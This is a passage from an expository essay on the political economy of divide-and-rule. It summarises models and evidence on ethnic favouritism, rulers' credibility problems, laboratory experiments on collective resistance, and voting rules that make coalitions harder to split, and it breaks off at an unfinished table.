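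The extra light disappeared within two years after power passed to another group. This fits Padró i Miquel's further prediction that rulers prefer to give supporters benefits that end when the ruler falls. A government job gives a supporter more reason to defend the ruler than a road does, because the road will still be there after a coup. The prediction is harder to reconcile with Kenya, where presidents built many roads in their home districts.

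*Regional Favoritism*, a newer paper by Düben, Hodler and Raschky, uses new data from many more countries and examines leaders' birthplaces instead of their ethnic homelands. It confirms that a leader's birth region is brighter at night while the leader is in office, and finds a larger effect in countries with many ethnic groups.

### Favouritism or fear?

These studies measure who gets the money, but not why people support the ruler. Presidents might build roads for their own group out of affection or to win votes, even if nobody feared a rival group. The fear model predicts more specifically that supporters tolerate worse government when removing their leader is more likely to bring another group to power.

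*Reservations and the politics of fear* (Anderson and Francois 2023) comes closer to testing this. Some Indian villages reserve political office for members of a particular group, usually a disadvantaged one. Such a quota reduces the choice of candidates, which might make government worse, but it also lets the group's members replace a bad leader without handing the office to another group. In the opening comparison, supporters who did not have to fear the rival would insist on 60 instead of 30.

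Anderson and Francois found, as their model predicts, that the quotas improved government only if the group was neither extremely strong nor extremely weak. A very strong group presumably had little reason to fear losing the office. The result supports the fear mechanism more directly than the studies of roads and lights do, although a village leader has far less power than a dictator to make people fear the alternative.

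Research on African cabinets seems to contradict the picture of one group ruling while another gets nothing. Quartz's *African governments are surprisingly ethnically inclusive but that's never stopped coups* describes a study of 15 countries by Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, who found that each group's share of cabinet posts was very close to its share of the population, even for top posts such as finance and defence. The leader's own group had only a small advantage.

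However, a cabinet seat doesn't necessarily bring money to the minister's region. Kenya's cabinets also included several groups, but Burgess and colleagues found that road spending favored the president's ethnic group, and to a lesser extent the vice president's, but not those of other ministers. Ministers may keep the benefits of office for themselves, or accept a post in return for keeping their group quiet.

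If cabinet posts do benefit whole groups, the fear model applies less well to these countries. Suppose a ruler from the rival group would share power and leave the supporters 50 instead of 10. The supporters would then remove any ruler of their own who left them less than 54.

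## Why a ruler's promises may not be believed

A rival ruler's offer to share power reassures people only if they believe he will keep sharing it once he is secure. Most of the bribes in the earlier sections also depend on the ruler's promise being believed. In the stag hunt, the ruler pays B 4.1 for staying passive, slightly more than the 4 that B could gain by resisting with A. If B thinks the ruler is only 50 per cent likely to pay, the promise has to exceed 8, and a larger promise is more tempting to break.

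The models mostly assume that the ruler's promises are believed. In the kleptocracy model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the ruler makes B an offer that takes effect in the same period, and B expects the usual tax to return in the next. B therefore has to trust the ruler for only one period, but it still has to be fairly sure of him. In the example with a discount factor of 0.3, B refuses to join A only if it thinks the ruler is at least 86 per cent likely to keep the promise rather than tax B at the usual 50 per cent.

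In Dal Bó's model, the developer pays only after the vote, but Dal Bó assumes that the developer keeps every promise, perhaps to protect its reputation with other committees.

### Concessions under a passing threat

People who can threaten a ruler now may want a guarantee that outlasts the threat. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, use this to explain why rich elites gave poorer people the vote. In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war. While the threat lasts, the rich can tax themselves and give the money to the poor. Once it passes, the rich have no reason to continue, and the poor know this. If the rich extend the vote instead, the poor can set the taxes themselves.

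Let *E* be a poor person's income per period without redistribution, *D* the income with as much redistribution as possible, and *R* the income after a revolution, which destroys some of the country's wealth. The threat is present in any period with probability *q*, and δ is the discount factor. A poor person who accepts concessions gets *D* now, and in each later period gets *D* if the threat is present and *E* if it is not. Concessions are enough to prevent a revolution if

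δ(1 − *q*)(*D* − *E*) ≤ *D* − *R*

The left side is what the poor expect to lose per period because the payments stop in quiet times. The right side is the advantage of full redistribution over revolution.

If *E* is 10, *D* is 16, *R* is 14 and δ is 0.9, concessions are enough to prevent a revolt only if the threat is present in at least 63 per cent of periods. A well-organised opposition that can revolt at almost any time is therefore less likely to get the vote, because the rich have to keep paying it anyway.

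Below 63 per cent, the rich may still be able to pay the poor instead of giving them the vote. The poor might accept money in this crisis if they were sure of getting the vote in the next one, but they can't be sure, because the rich would then offer money again. The original proposition omitted such cases, and Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction under the same title.

| Periods in which the threat is present | Chance that the rich extend the vote when it is |
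|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 70% | 0% |

In the two middle rows, the rich offer money in the remaining cases, and the poor sometimes revolt anyway.

These figures assume that nobody reacts to past behaviour. If the poor remember broken promises, the rich can also promise smaller payments in quiet periods, knowing that the poor will not trust them in the next crisis if the payments stop. Suppose one person in five is rich and earns 70 without redistribution. The rich will keep such a promise if the threat is present in at least about 18 per cent of periods, instead of 63 per cent. Reputation therefore helps considerably, but not for a group that can rarely revolt.

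### What happened to the concessions

Germany had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, and its elite created a welfare state without giving up control of politics. Britain and France, where workers were less organised, extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson see this contrast as support for their theory. They also quote Earl Grey, the British prime minister, who said in 1831 that he wanted electoral reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misinterpret Grey's statements. Other evidence suggests that a passing threat can matter. After the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, democratic reforms followed in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal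 role in spurring democratisation*.

In the model, nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. But in France, restrictions introduced in 1850 disenfranchised 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Theory of Political Transitions*, point to military coups in Latin America that aimed to reduce redistribution. The vote is harder to withdraw than a payment, but a group that can no longer resist may lose both.

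*Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) tests Acemoglu and Robinson's theory in Imperial Russia. In 1864 the tsar created local assemblies called zemstva, which could raise taxes and spend them on schools and health care. The law fixed the peasants' share of seats separately for each of 365 districts. Peasants received fewer seats where they had rebelled more often between 1851 and 1863. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts this result, whereas most others predict the opposite.

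However, the same study casts doubt on this explanation. If seats made promises credible, frequent unrest should have increased redistribution more in districts without a zemstvo, where peasants could rely only on the threat of revolt. Dower and colleagues, who measured redistribution by the spread of rural schools, found the reverse. The government may have given restive peasants fewer seats simply because it feared them.

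Russia also provides an example of a promise that lost much of its value when officials carried it out. Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861 but left the division of the land largely to the local nobility, who arranged it in their own favour. Unrest among the former serfs rose sharply.

### Supporters who can remove their leader

Some rulers need people to fight for them, which is harder to secure than having them stay at home. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) studies a leader who recruits captains by promising them an income if he wins power. Once he wins, he doesn't need them until the next challenger appears, so he is tempted not to pay.

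In Myerson's example, the ruler of an island collects 90 a year, and a challenger arrives every five years on average. Fighting costs each captain 5, and everyone discounts future income by 5 per cent a year. If both sides have 30 captains, each side has an even chance of winning, and a captain will fight for an income of 2.5 a year. The ruler then pays his captains 75 a year in total and keeps 15. Allowing for the risk of losing a later battle, keeping his promise to pay them is worth 100 to him. If he pays nobody, he keeps all 90 a year until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360. The captains can work this out, so they will not fight for him.

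The promise becomes credible only if the captains can punish the ruler together. The table shows how this affects his ability to recruit.

| If the ruler cheats one captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|
| Only that captain deserts him | 12 |
| All captains desert him when the next challenger arrives | 16 |
| The captains bring him down at once | 38 |

Leaders who can make the most credible promise will each recruit 30 captains, so a leader who can't make that promise will find no supporters. Myerson shows that this holds quite generally, unless a larger force adds little to the chance of winning. A leader who wants power therefore benefits from giving his supporters a court or council where they can compare how he treats them and, if necessary, turn against him.

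Myerson argues that whether such a court also demands the ruler's remaining 15 depends on what its members expect of each other, which a leader can influence when he first recruits them. If they insisted on equal shares for everyone, they would also want fewer members, because each newcomer would reduce their income. In the example, the group would have 18 members instead of 30, which would make it weaker in battle.

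Like an opposition, the captains need a way to learn what the ruler has done to others and confidence that the others will act, and divide-and-rule destroys both. Suppose the two groups in the stag hunt face the same choice every year. If the ruler cheats B, he saves 4.1 once. If A and B respond by revolting, he loses the 7.9 a year he would have kept after paying the bribe, so he will pay if his discount factor is at least 0.34. But if he has ruined the trust between A and B, he can cheat B without risk, so B has no reason to believe his promise.

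This hardly matters if the ruler only wants B to stay at home, because B will not resist without A anyway. It matters when he needs B to defend him against an invader and can pay only afterwards. Breaking up a coalition can therefore give a ruler obedience without payment but leave him unable to secure loyal service by promising to pay for it later.

A ruler can partly avoid the conflict by keeping his supporters united and dividing everyone else. Myerson notes that courtiers may keep trusting a leader who cheats people they see as outsiders. Stalin and Ivan the Terrible went further and terrorised their own courtiers, who were too suspicious of one another to act together. Myerson treats such cases as exceptions in which early supporters failed to foresee how the leader would behave. That may be true, but these cases also show that a ruler who has already won power can sometimes rely on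 fear instead of promises. After Stalin's death, the Soviet elite obtained secure privileges, as the theory predicts.

### Three weak players against a strong one

A ruler's opponents may also stay united because he cannot make credible promises. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) study players who can eliminate each other by force and cannot make binding promises. A coalition can eliminate everyone else if it has more than half the total power. Its members then share the spoils in proportion to their power, but some of them may later eliminate the others in the same way.

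Suppose A, B, C and D have power 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a coalition needs more than 11. D can reach this with any one partner, but D would then have more than half of their combined power and could eliminate the partner. If D joins C, for example, D has 10 out of 15. Two partners would be no safer, because even B and C together have only 9 against D's 10. So nobody joins D, whatever D promises.

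A, B and C have 12 between them and can eliminate D. Afterwards, A and B could eliminate C, since they have 7 of the 12. But A refuses, because B would then have 4 of the remaining 7 and could eliminate A. The weaker partner in any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so the three stay together even though none of them has promised anything.

The outcome changes as D becomes stronger:

| D's power | Total power | Who survives |
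|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | A, B and C |
| 12 | 24 | All four |
| 13 | 25 | D |

With a power of 12, D has exactly half the total, so neither D nor the others together can eliminate the other side. Anyone who helped D would still be the next victim. With 13, D can eliminate all the others without a partner, and so without promising anything. The weaker players therefore have to act before D reaches 13. D, however, could survive by giving up power. If D fell to 4.5, A and B would prefer D to C as a partner, because they would get a larger share of the spoils, and the new coalition would also be stable.

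The coalition against D requires its members to look ahead and care enough about the future. Suppose the spoils are 100 per period, so A gets 25 in each period as long as the three stay together. If D could pay A the whole 100 before eliminating it, A would accept whenever its discount factor was below 0.75. The model rules out such payments, while in the kleptocracy model they are the ruler's main tool.

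### Reputation, advance payment, hostages and guarantors

A *reputation* works only if people other than the victim hear about a broken promise and care about it. Otherwise, the ruler loses only the person he cheated, like the leader in Myerson's model who cheats one captain and keeps the rest. Mobutu's officials must have known that he often sent their predecessors to prison, yet he could still fill the posts. A post pays its holder every month, so an official need not trust a promise of a distant reward.

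*Payment in advance* requires the ruler to trust the recipient, instead of the other way round. If B has already received 4.1 in the stag hunt, it can still gain 4 by resisting with A. Paying in small instalments limits what either side can lose, but it doesn't help when one side has to do something irreversible, such as handing over its weapons. Myerson considers an advance payment that would show captains that the leader is hiring only as many as he intends to keep. In the example, this would cost 12.5 per captain, or 375 for all 30, which is more than four years of the island's revenue. Even then, the captains could not rely on a leader they could not punish together.

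The ruler could also give B a *hostage*, something he would lose by breaking the promise. Medieval kings sometimes handed over relatives. To secure a payment of 4.1, the hostage must be worth more than 4.1 to the ruler. It should preferably be worth little to B, who might otherwise keep it. In politics, the most convincing hostage is often a share of power, which B can use against the ruler. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only if they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers. *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* (Myerson 2008) finds a similar trade-off when a ruler wants to attract investors. Political liberalisation makes investors less afraid that he will seize their property, but puts his position at greater risk.

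This risk appears serious in Roessler's data on African governments, where rulers were especially likely to expel the allies who had helped them gain power. Giving these allies ministries made the original bargain more credible but also gave the ruler a reason to break it.

A *third party* can guarantee a ruler's promise if it is able and willing to punish him for breaking it. A king can make a provincial governor keep his promises, as Myerson notes of leaders below the top of a hierarchy, but the king has no superior to enforce his own. A foreign power may do so, though it may lose interest after a few years or find the ruler more useful than the people he has cheated. The Belgian and French troops in the Congo protected Mobutu rather than the people who had relied on his promises. Automatic escrow of the kind used for blockchain bribes does not need a guarantor's goodwill, but it can hold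 only money and pay out only in response to a computer-readable event.

### When the opposition cannot commit either

A ruler's opponents have to believe each other too. Suppose that only A, B and C exist, with power 3, 4 and 5, and that C is the ruler. Together, A and B are strong enough to remove C. But A knows that B would then be strong enough to eliminate A, so A leaves C in place. C survives without bribing or threatening anyone, because B cannot credibly promise not to eliminate A.

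B could solve this problem by giving up a quarter of its power. A and B would then have 3 each, enough to remove C with a combined 6 out of 11, and neither could eliminate the other. B would also gain, since it would get half the spoils instead of a third. But B would have to disarm before the revolt, in a way that A could check and B could not reverse, while the ruler was still there to take advantage of it.

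Sudan shows what can happen when the partners do not find such a solution. In 2019, amid mass protests, the army and a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces, removed President Omar al-Bashir. They then agreed to share power with civilians. In 2021 the two forces pushed the civilians aside, and in 2023 they went to war with each other. In the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, the weaker force would have foreseen this and protected the civilians. In Sudan, the weaker force's leaders may have misjudged their partners, or each side may have thought it was strong enough to win.

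Fear of the other group creates a similar problem in Padró i Miquel's model. A would abandon its ruler if B's leaders could guarantee it fair treatment, but once in power those leaders would gain by taxing A more heavily. They might offer A's members control of some army units as security, but A's ruler could warn his supporters that B would disband those units later, and he might well be right.

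An opposition leader's followers, like Myerson's captains, will take risks for him only if they expect a reward after victory. Myerson suggests that a clandestine organisation such as al-Qaeda may need a secure base where activists can meet their leaders. A ruler who keeps opposition leaders from meeting their followers as a group therefore makes the leaders' promises harder to believe, even if they can still send each follower a message.

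## Experiments on resisting a leader who divides

Historical records seldom show what would have happened if a ruler's opponents had been able to talk in private, or if the ruler had not known who defied him. In a laboratory, researchers can change one such condition at a time. In the experiments on exclusive contracts, a seller paid people to cooperate, but most laboratory studies of resistance use a harsher game, in which a leader robs people and may share the loot.

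### Weingast's game

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argued that rulers respect their citizens' rights if citizens would jointly resist any violation. This requires those who gain from a violation to side with those who lose. Agreed limits, such as those in a constitution, can make joint resistance easier.

The earlier example of a leader who robs one responder and shares the loot with the other comes from Weingast's game. Resisting costs each group 1 and works only if both do it. Cason and Mui used these payoffs in the laboratory:

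| | Leader | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader robs nobody | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| The leader robs A, and neither group resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| The leader robs A, and only A resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| The leader robs A, and only B resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| The leader robs both, and neither resists | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Both groups resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the groups play only once, a selfish B therefore lets the leader rob A, and A gives in.

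Weingast argued that repetition can deter the leader. Suppose everyone expects A and B to defend each other until one of them fails to do so. After that, neither resists again and the leader robs both in every round. When the leader robs A, B can stay passive and get 9 now and 2 in each later round, or resist alongside A and get 7 now and 8 later. With a discount factor of δ, resisting is at least as good if

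7 + 8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 1/4. A leader who robs anyone then gets 0 instead of 6, so the leader robs nobody.

Cason and Mui object that repetition also helps the leader, who can keep robbing A as long as B goes along, but turn on B as soon as B resists. Suppose there is a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. B can then expect a total of 72 by going along for good. If B resists in the first round and A resists for B in the second, the leader gives up and B gets about 62. If A doesn't resist, B becomes the permanent victim and gets about 20. A selfish B therefore does worse by resisting, even if A helps in return. If B dislikes the robbery enough to accept getting 10 less, it still has to be fairly sure that A feels the same way.

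Weingast's argument assumes that a leader who has got away with robbing A will then rob B too. In the laboratory, leaders soon learned not to rob both. When they did so in the first ten rounds, the victims jointly resisted 69 per cent of the time, and the leader earned about 3.7 on average, less than the 6 for robbing nobody. After those ten rounds, more than 95 per cent of robberies had a single victim, so a beneficiary who did not resist had little reason to expect to be robbed too.

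### Messages between strangers

Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, tested the game without letting participants build up trust or a reputation. Without messages, leaders robbed nobody in only 7 per cent of cases. That share rose to between 25 and 37 per cent when the two responders facing the leader could tell each other whether they intended to resist, depending on whether they communicated before or after the leader's decision.

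The messages were not binding, so they should have made no difference to selfish players. Some beneficiaries must therefore have been willing to give up money to defeat the leader, and the messages helped victims to find them. According to Cason and Mui, Rigdon and Smith (2010) also found that communication reduced robbery and saw further signs that participants cared about more than their own earnings.

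When the leader could read responders' messages, responders changed what they wrote, and leaders used the messages to choose whom to rob. A ruler who can monitor conversations can find out which supporters are wavering. Cason and Mui mention a Chinese rule that required microblog users to register under their real names.

A leader who tries to divide the responders earns 8 if it works and 0 if it fails, while a leader who robs nobody earns 6. Dividing therefore earns more on average as long as the responders resist together less than a quarter of the time.

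### Playing with the same people again

In a 2014 study of repetition, Cason and Mui compared 378 new participants from universities in Australia and the United States with 144 from the 2007 experiment. Some played with the same two people for 50 rounds, some for 8, and some until an eight-sided die came up 8. In some sessions, the responders could send each other one private message per round, saying whether they intended to resist. The table gives averages after the first 20 rounds. Joint resistance is the share of attempts to divide that both responders resisted.

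| Partners | Robbery without messages | Robbery with messages | Joint resistance without messages | Joint resistance with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ones every round | 93% | 75% | 7% | 15% |
| The same for 8 rounds | 80% | 60% | 8% | 16% |
| The same until the die ends the game | 88% | 53% | 10% | 27% |
| The same for 50 rounds | 67% | 44% | 14% | 22% |

Repetition alone clearly reduced robbery only when people stayed together for all 50 rounds. Weingast's argument concerns games with no known end. The game with the die comes closest to this, but its reduction in robbery was not statistically significant. In five of its six sessions without messages, leaders robbed someone in at least 93 per cent of rounds. In the sixth they did so in only 40 per cent, so strangers can occasionally reach something like the outcome Weingast described.

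Leaders also punished beneficiaries who resisted. In eight-round games where the leader divided in the first round and only the beneficiary resisted, the leader then targeted that beneficiary in 8 of 9 cases. When both responders resisted, the leader did so in 10 of 13. These counts somewhat exaggerate the danger because they include only games in which the leader robbed someone in at least six of the eight rounds, which leaves out leaders who gave up early.

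In 30 eight-round games, the leader tried to divide the responders but later stopped robbing them. The beneficiary had resisted in 26 of these games. Resisting was risky for the beneficiary, but leaders seldom stopped without it.

Cason and Mui tested whether this risk kept beneficiaries passive by shuffling the responders' labels every round in some of the eight-round games. The leader could see that a beneficiary had resisted but not which of the two people it was. Beneficiaries resisted 30 per cent of the time with shuffled labels, compared with 13 per cent with fixed ones. Joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 per cent, about the rate at which dividing the responders stops being profitable for the leader.

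Private messages also raised resistance, but it mattered who sent them. Combining all the games with messages gives the following results:

| Who said they would resist | Attempts to divide | Both resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

Victims want help in any case, so the beneficiary learns little from a victim's message. The beneficiary's message is more informative, because a selfish beneficiary has no reason to encourage resistance. The messages predicted responders' choices better than their behaviour in earlier rounds. Exchanging messages also helped some people avoid resisting alone. But even when both responders said they would resist, about two in five of the leader's robberies succeeded.

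The average rates of joint resistance understate how willing people were to resist at the start. Leaders tended to stop robbing pairs who had defeated them, so later attempts were mostly against pairs who had not. In the eight-round games and the games with the die, when messages were allowed, the rate of joint resistance was 26 to 33 per cent in the first three rounds and 11 to 16 per cent afterwards.

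### Free conversation and decisions by groups

In Cason and Mui's *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (2015), joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent when responders could write freely instead of sending yes-or-no messages. At that rate, dividing earns a leader about 3.4 on average, little more than half of what robbing nobody earns. Participants also had several chances to indicate their intentions, but this mattered less than being able to choose their own words. Wang and Houser, who studied coordination more generally, suggest that free text conveys both what the writer intends to do and how strongly the writer wants others to follow.

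In Agranov and Tergiman's committees, private messages helped the proposer. The results may differ because committee members could write to the proposer and undercut each other, whereas Cason and Mui's responders wrote to one another.

Most models of divide-and-rule treat a group as one player. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, therefore replaced each individual with a group. Other experiments had suggested that groups decide more selfishly than individuals, which would make beneficiaries less willing to resist. But groups resisted and were divided by leaders at the same rates as individuals, and messages again helped them resist. This gives the models some support, although a laboratory group makes one decision together, while each member of a real group can leave resisting to the others.

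### Does the threat of revolt make the privileged share?

Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation of why elites extended the vote assumes that a threatened elite will make concessions. Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen (2020), in *Does the threat of overthrow discipline the elites?*, tested this assumption in Bonn with 63 groups of six people. The researchers ranked each group's members at random. In every round, members met in pairs, and each could claim a prize or concede it. If exactly one claimed, that person got 10 and the other got 1. Otherwise, neither got anything. The ranking indicated who should claim, but nobody had to follow it.

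In some groups, the person who got the 10 could give part of it to the other. In some groups, if all three pairs failed to agree in the same round, this counted as an overthrow and the group received a new random ranking. The three lowest-ranked members could force an overthrow only when each was paired with one of the top three, which happens in 40 per cent of rounds, and they lost money every time they tried.

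The threat of overthrow did not make people share more. The average gift was 2.1 with the threat and 2.0 without it. Of the 15 groups that could both share and revolt, 14 had at least one overthrow. Members of these groups who started in the top half earned 3.6 per round, compared with 4.6 in groups that could share but not revolt. Those who started in the bottom half did not gain significantly.

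Six of the 15 groups had no overthrow in the second half of the game. Their high-ranked members gave away more than those in the other groups (2.5 versus 1.4) and also earned more (5.0 versus 3.3). They had already been more generous in the first half, so they had probably not learned from the fall of others. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues conclude that overthrows eventually replaced the privileged with people who were generous anyway, rather than teaching the privileged to share. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were so few groups and they were sorted by how they turned out.

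*Fairness is What You Can Get Away With* (Gordon and Puurtinen, 2025) reports an experiment with 256 students in Finland in which the threat of resistance did have an effect. In each of about 20 rounds, a proposer divided 100 points, keeping at most 70 and sharing the rest equally among three responders. Each responder could then put up to 10 points into a pot. The larger the pot, the more likely the proposer was to lose everything they had kept that round. The responders did not receive the points the proposer lost or get their contributions back.

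| Collective rejection | Average offer to the three responders | Successful rejections per group |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 51 | none |
| Hard | 52 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 63 | 4.3 |
| Easy | 66 | 6.0 |

An equal division among all four would have given the responders 75. Proposers whose offers were easy to reject made better offers as soon as they learned the rule, before anyone had rejected an offer, and rejections had no noticeable effect on later offers. The threat of rejection therefore worked mainly because proposers anticipated it. When rejection was likely to succeed only if all three responders paid nearly the maximum, proposers offered hardly more than when rejection was impossible.

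The Finnish proposers may have been more responsive than the privileged players in Bonn because a proposer bore the whole loss from a rejection. In Bonn, a gift from one high-ranked member also helped protect the other two, so each had a reason to leave the giving to the others. If this is right, free riding can weaken an elite as well as its opponents. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues attribute the result to short-sightedness, and the experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question.

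The privileged players in these two experiments could not choose which opponents to buy off. The Finnish proposer had to treat all three responders alike, and in Bonn chance decided whom a player met and could pay. Cason and Mui's leaders could choose, and when robbing both responders provoked joint resistance, most switched to robbing one and paying the other. The threat of revolt may therefore lead a ruler to make concessions to everybody only if it is hard to make them to a few.

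### People who resist at their own expense

In Cason and Mui's game, a beneficiary who helps to defeat the leader gives up 2, while the victim gains at least 5 and the leader loses 8. Beneficiaries resisted in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of cases, and victims in 30 to 60 per cent. Victims may have resisted for selfish reasons, because resisting is in their interest if they think there is at least a 1/6 chance that the beneficiary will join. A beneficiary has no selfish reason to resist among strangers who will not meet again.

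Joint resistance both helps the victim and hurts the leader, so the results don't show which effect the beneficiaries wanted. In the Finnish experiment, a rejection hurt the proposer without giving the points to anyone, yet responders spent points on rejection in just over a quarter of their decisions. Some may have hoped for better offers later. Responders also contributed when they had little chance of success. Where rejection was hard, those who contributed gave 8 of the 10 points they could spend, though they came to tolerate worse offers as the game went on.

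These experiments suggest that a substantial minority of people will pay to oppose a leader who treats someone else unfairly, and that they achieve much more if the victims, but not the leader, can identify them. Cason and Mui argue that this gives rulers a reason to restrict even non-political clubs and meetings, because people learn there whom they can rely on.

Resisting cost participants little. In the United States they typically earned $25 to $40 for about 50 rounds, so resisting as a beneficiary cost them about 20 cents. The leader could not hurt anyone physically, and a victim who resisted alone lost only 1. If that loss were 20, the victim would need to be at least 80 per cent sure of the beneficiary's help, instead of about 17 per cent. Beneficiaries would also risk losing more by helping.

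Having only two responders also matters, because one beneficiary willing to resist is enough to defeat the leader. Suppose instead that there are ten beneficiaries, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of being willing to resist. If the victims need the support of only two, they will get it about 85 per cent of the time. If they need all ten, their chance is about six in a million. The same willingness to resist can therefore leave a ruler likely to be defeated or almost completely safe, depending on how many supporters the ruler can lose and still stay in power.

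Most of the participants were students, who may be more or less public-spirited than other people. The experimenters also assigned the role of leader, which may matter more because real rulers have usually had to defeat rivals to gain power and are probably better at dividing people. The responders were strangers with no history of conflict, and a beneficiary had nothing to fear from the victim once the leader had lost. By contrast, the supporters in Padró i Miquel's model keep a bad ruler because they fear what the other group would do to them.

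## Rules that make coalitions harder to split

Each way of dividing opponents depends on a condition that a rule could remove. The developer could buy three votes for three pennies only because the votes were public and the neighbours could not hold one another to an agreement. Most protective rules have drawbacks, and a ruler may be able to ignore them.

### Secret and public votes

A secret ballot stops the briber from basing payments on how each person voted. In Dal Bó's example, the developer then has to compensate two neighbours in full for their losses of 6 each, which raises the price to 12 from just three pennies. In a committee of nine, the price would be 30, still less than the members' total loss of 54.

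Secrecy gives less protection against bribery if officials publish the count. A result of three to nil, for instance, reveals every vote. Dal Bó finds that bribes which depend on the count can again be tiny, but they are complicated. Voters also have to know what the others have been offered, so anyone rigging a national election this way would probably have to advertise the bribes.

The drawback of secrecy is that constituents can't hold their representatives to account. Suppose the three committee members are elected, and each values the seat at 3. If votes are secret, constituents know only that the committee approved a bad sale, so they replace all three members. Each member then loses 9 if the sale passes, and buying two votes costs the developer 18. If votes are public, only those who voted yes lose their seats. The developer pays each of the three members 3 for the seat and again promises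 6 for a pivotal vote, which it never has to pay. The total is 9, half the price under secrecy.

If a seat is worth 15, the price is 42 under either rule. Public voting then does no harm and lets constituents keep honest members and remove the others. Dal Bó concludes that votes in a general election should be secret, since voters answer to nobody, while legislators should vote in public if their constituents are attentive and well informed. When Dal Bó made this argument in 2004, the European Central Bank, whose members might have felt pressure from their home countries, kept votes secret, while the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve made them public. This fits the theory, but three central banks are too few to test it well.

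The evidence on general elections is better. In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson (2008) studied Chile, which made its ballot effectively secret in 1958. Before the reform, right-wing parties did much better in places where many farm workers depended on a landlord. This advantage disappeared after the reform, which suggests that landlords had controlled their workers' votes.

Buyers can also adapt. In *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, Cox and Kousser (1981) found that after New York introduced the secret ballot, the state's rural newspapers reported more cases of parties paying their opponents' supporters to stay at home. A party could no longer see how people voted, but it could still see whether they went to the polls.

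### Parties, vetoes and the right to change the rule

If the neighbours can sign binding contracts with each other, they can raise the price of their votes as high as they like. Suppose their contract says that anyone who votes yes pays a fine of 6, to be shared by those who vote no. The developer's cheapest option is now to buy two votes for 15 each, or 30 in total. Each seller needs 6 for the loss of the green space, 6 for the fine, and 3 for the share of the other seller's fine that they would have received by voting no. After the sale and the fines, the neighbours are together 12 better off. Each extra 1 on the fine raises the total price by 3.

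A disciplined party could enforce such a contract, but a leader who can dictate members' votes can also sell them. If one neighbour decided for all three and cared only about his or her own loss, the developer would need to pay only 6.

A unanimity rule protects the neighbours without a contract. If all three have to agree, any one of them can block the sale, and the developer must compensate each in full. This costs 18, so the sale goes through only if the developer gains more than the neighbours lose.

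However, requiring unanimity encourages hold-up, in which someone whose consent is essential demands a large payment for it. Suppose an honest buyer offers a deal that would make each of three neighbours better off by 10. One of them can refuse to sign unless the other two hand over most of their combined gain of 20. If all three try this, a deal that would benefit everyone may fall through.

Unanimity also protects the existing arrangement. That suits the neighbours, who want to keep their green space, but not two groups who want to remove a ruler. In the stag hunt, the ruler had to bribe only B because removal required both groups.

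Dal Bó therefore considers a committee that normally decides by majority but can switch to unanimity after hearing the developer's offers. The members first vote secretly on whether to switch, then publicly on the sale. If the developer has made only the usual promises, a member whose vote decides whether to switch knows that the sale will go through for almost nothing under majority rule but fail under unanimity. Every member does best by voting to switch, so the developer can no longer capture the committee for free. The first vote has to be secret because the developer could otherwise buy it in the same way as the second.

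The protection this gives depends on how many members must support the switch. If all three must support it, the developer can block it by paying one member 6. If two must, the developer has to pay two members. If any one member can demand the switch, the developer has to compensate all three.

| How the neighbours decide | Developer's price |
|---|---|
| Public majority vote | 3 pennies |
| One neighbour decides alone | 6 |
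| Secret majority vote | 12 |
| Majority vote, but all three together can switch to unanimity | 6 |
| Majority vote, but any two can switch | 12 |
| Majority vote, but any one can switch | 18 |
| Unanimity | 18 |
| Public majority vote with a fine of 6 for voting yes | 30 |

If any one member can use the right, each member again has a veto and the hold-up problem returns. Committees whose members have different interests need an intermediate rule, and some may already have one. Leaders in the US Congress can send a bill through one committee or two, and each extra committee that can stop the bill has an effect like raising the required majority. Dal Bó cites Tullock's estimate that the two chambers and the president's veto together are equivalent to requiring a majority of about 60 per cent.

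A few honest members also make unanimity unnecessary. If two members of a committee of nine can't be bribed, a rule requiring seven votes makes each of the other seven pivotal.

### Equal offers and joint bargaining

A ban on unequal offers prevents a ruler from paying a few people well and leaving the rest with no better choice than to follow. In the earlier example of three groups that protect each other by staying independent, the ban doubled the ruler's cost from 9 to 18. But it doesn't help groups that each expect the others to sign, and it can fail when the ruler makes offers one after another.

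In *Plaintiffs Exploiting Plaintiffs*, Rutkowski and Stremitzer give a simple example of the kind of lawsuit Che and Spier study. Two plaintiffs would win $3 each at trial, but the trial costs $4 however many take part. Together they would gain $2. A plaintiff who went to trial alone would lose $1, so neither can credibly threaten to go alone. The table shows the total the defendant pays, ignoring pennies and assuming that the plaintiffs can coordinate their replies.

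| | Offers at the same time | Offers one after another |
|---|---|---|
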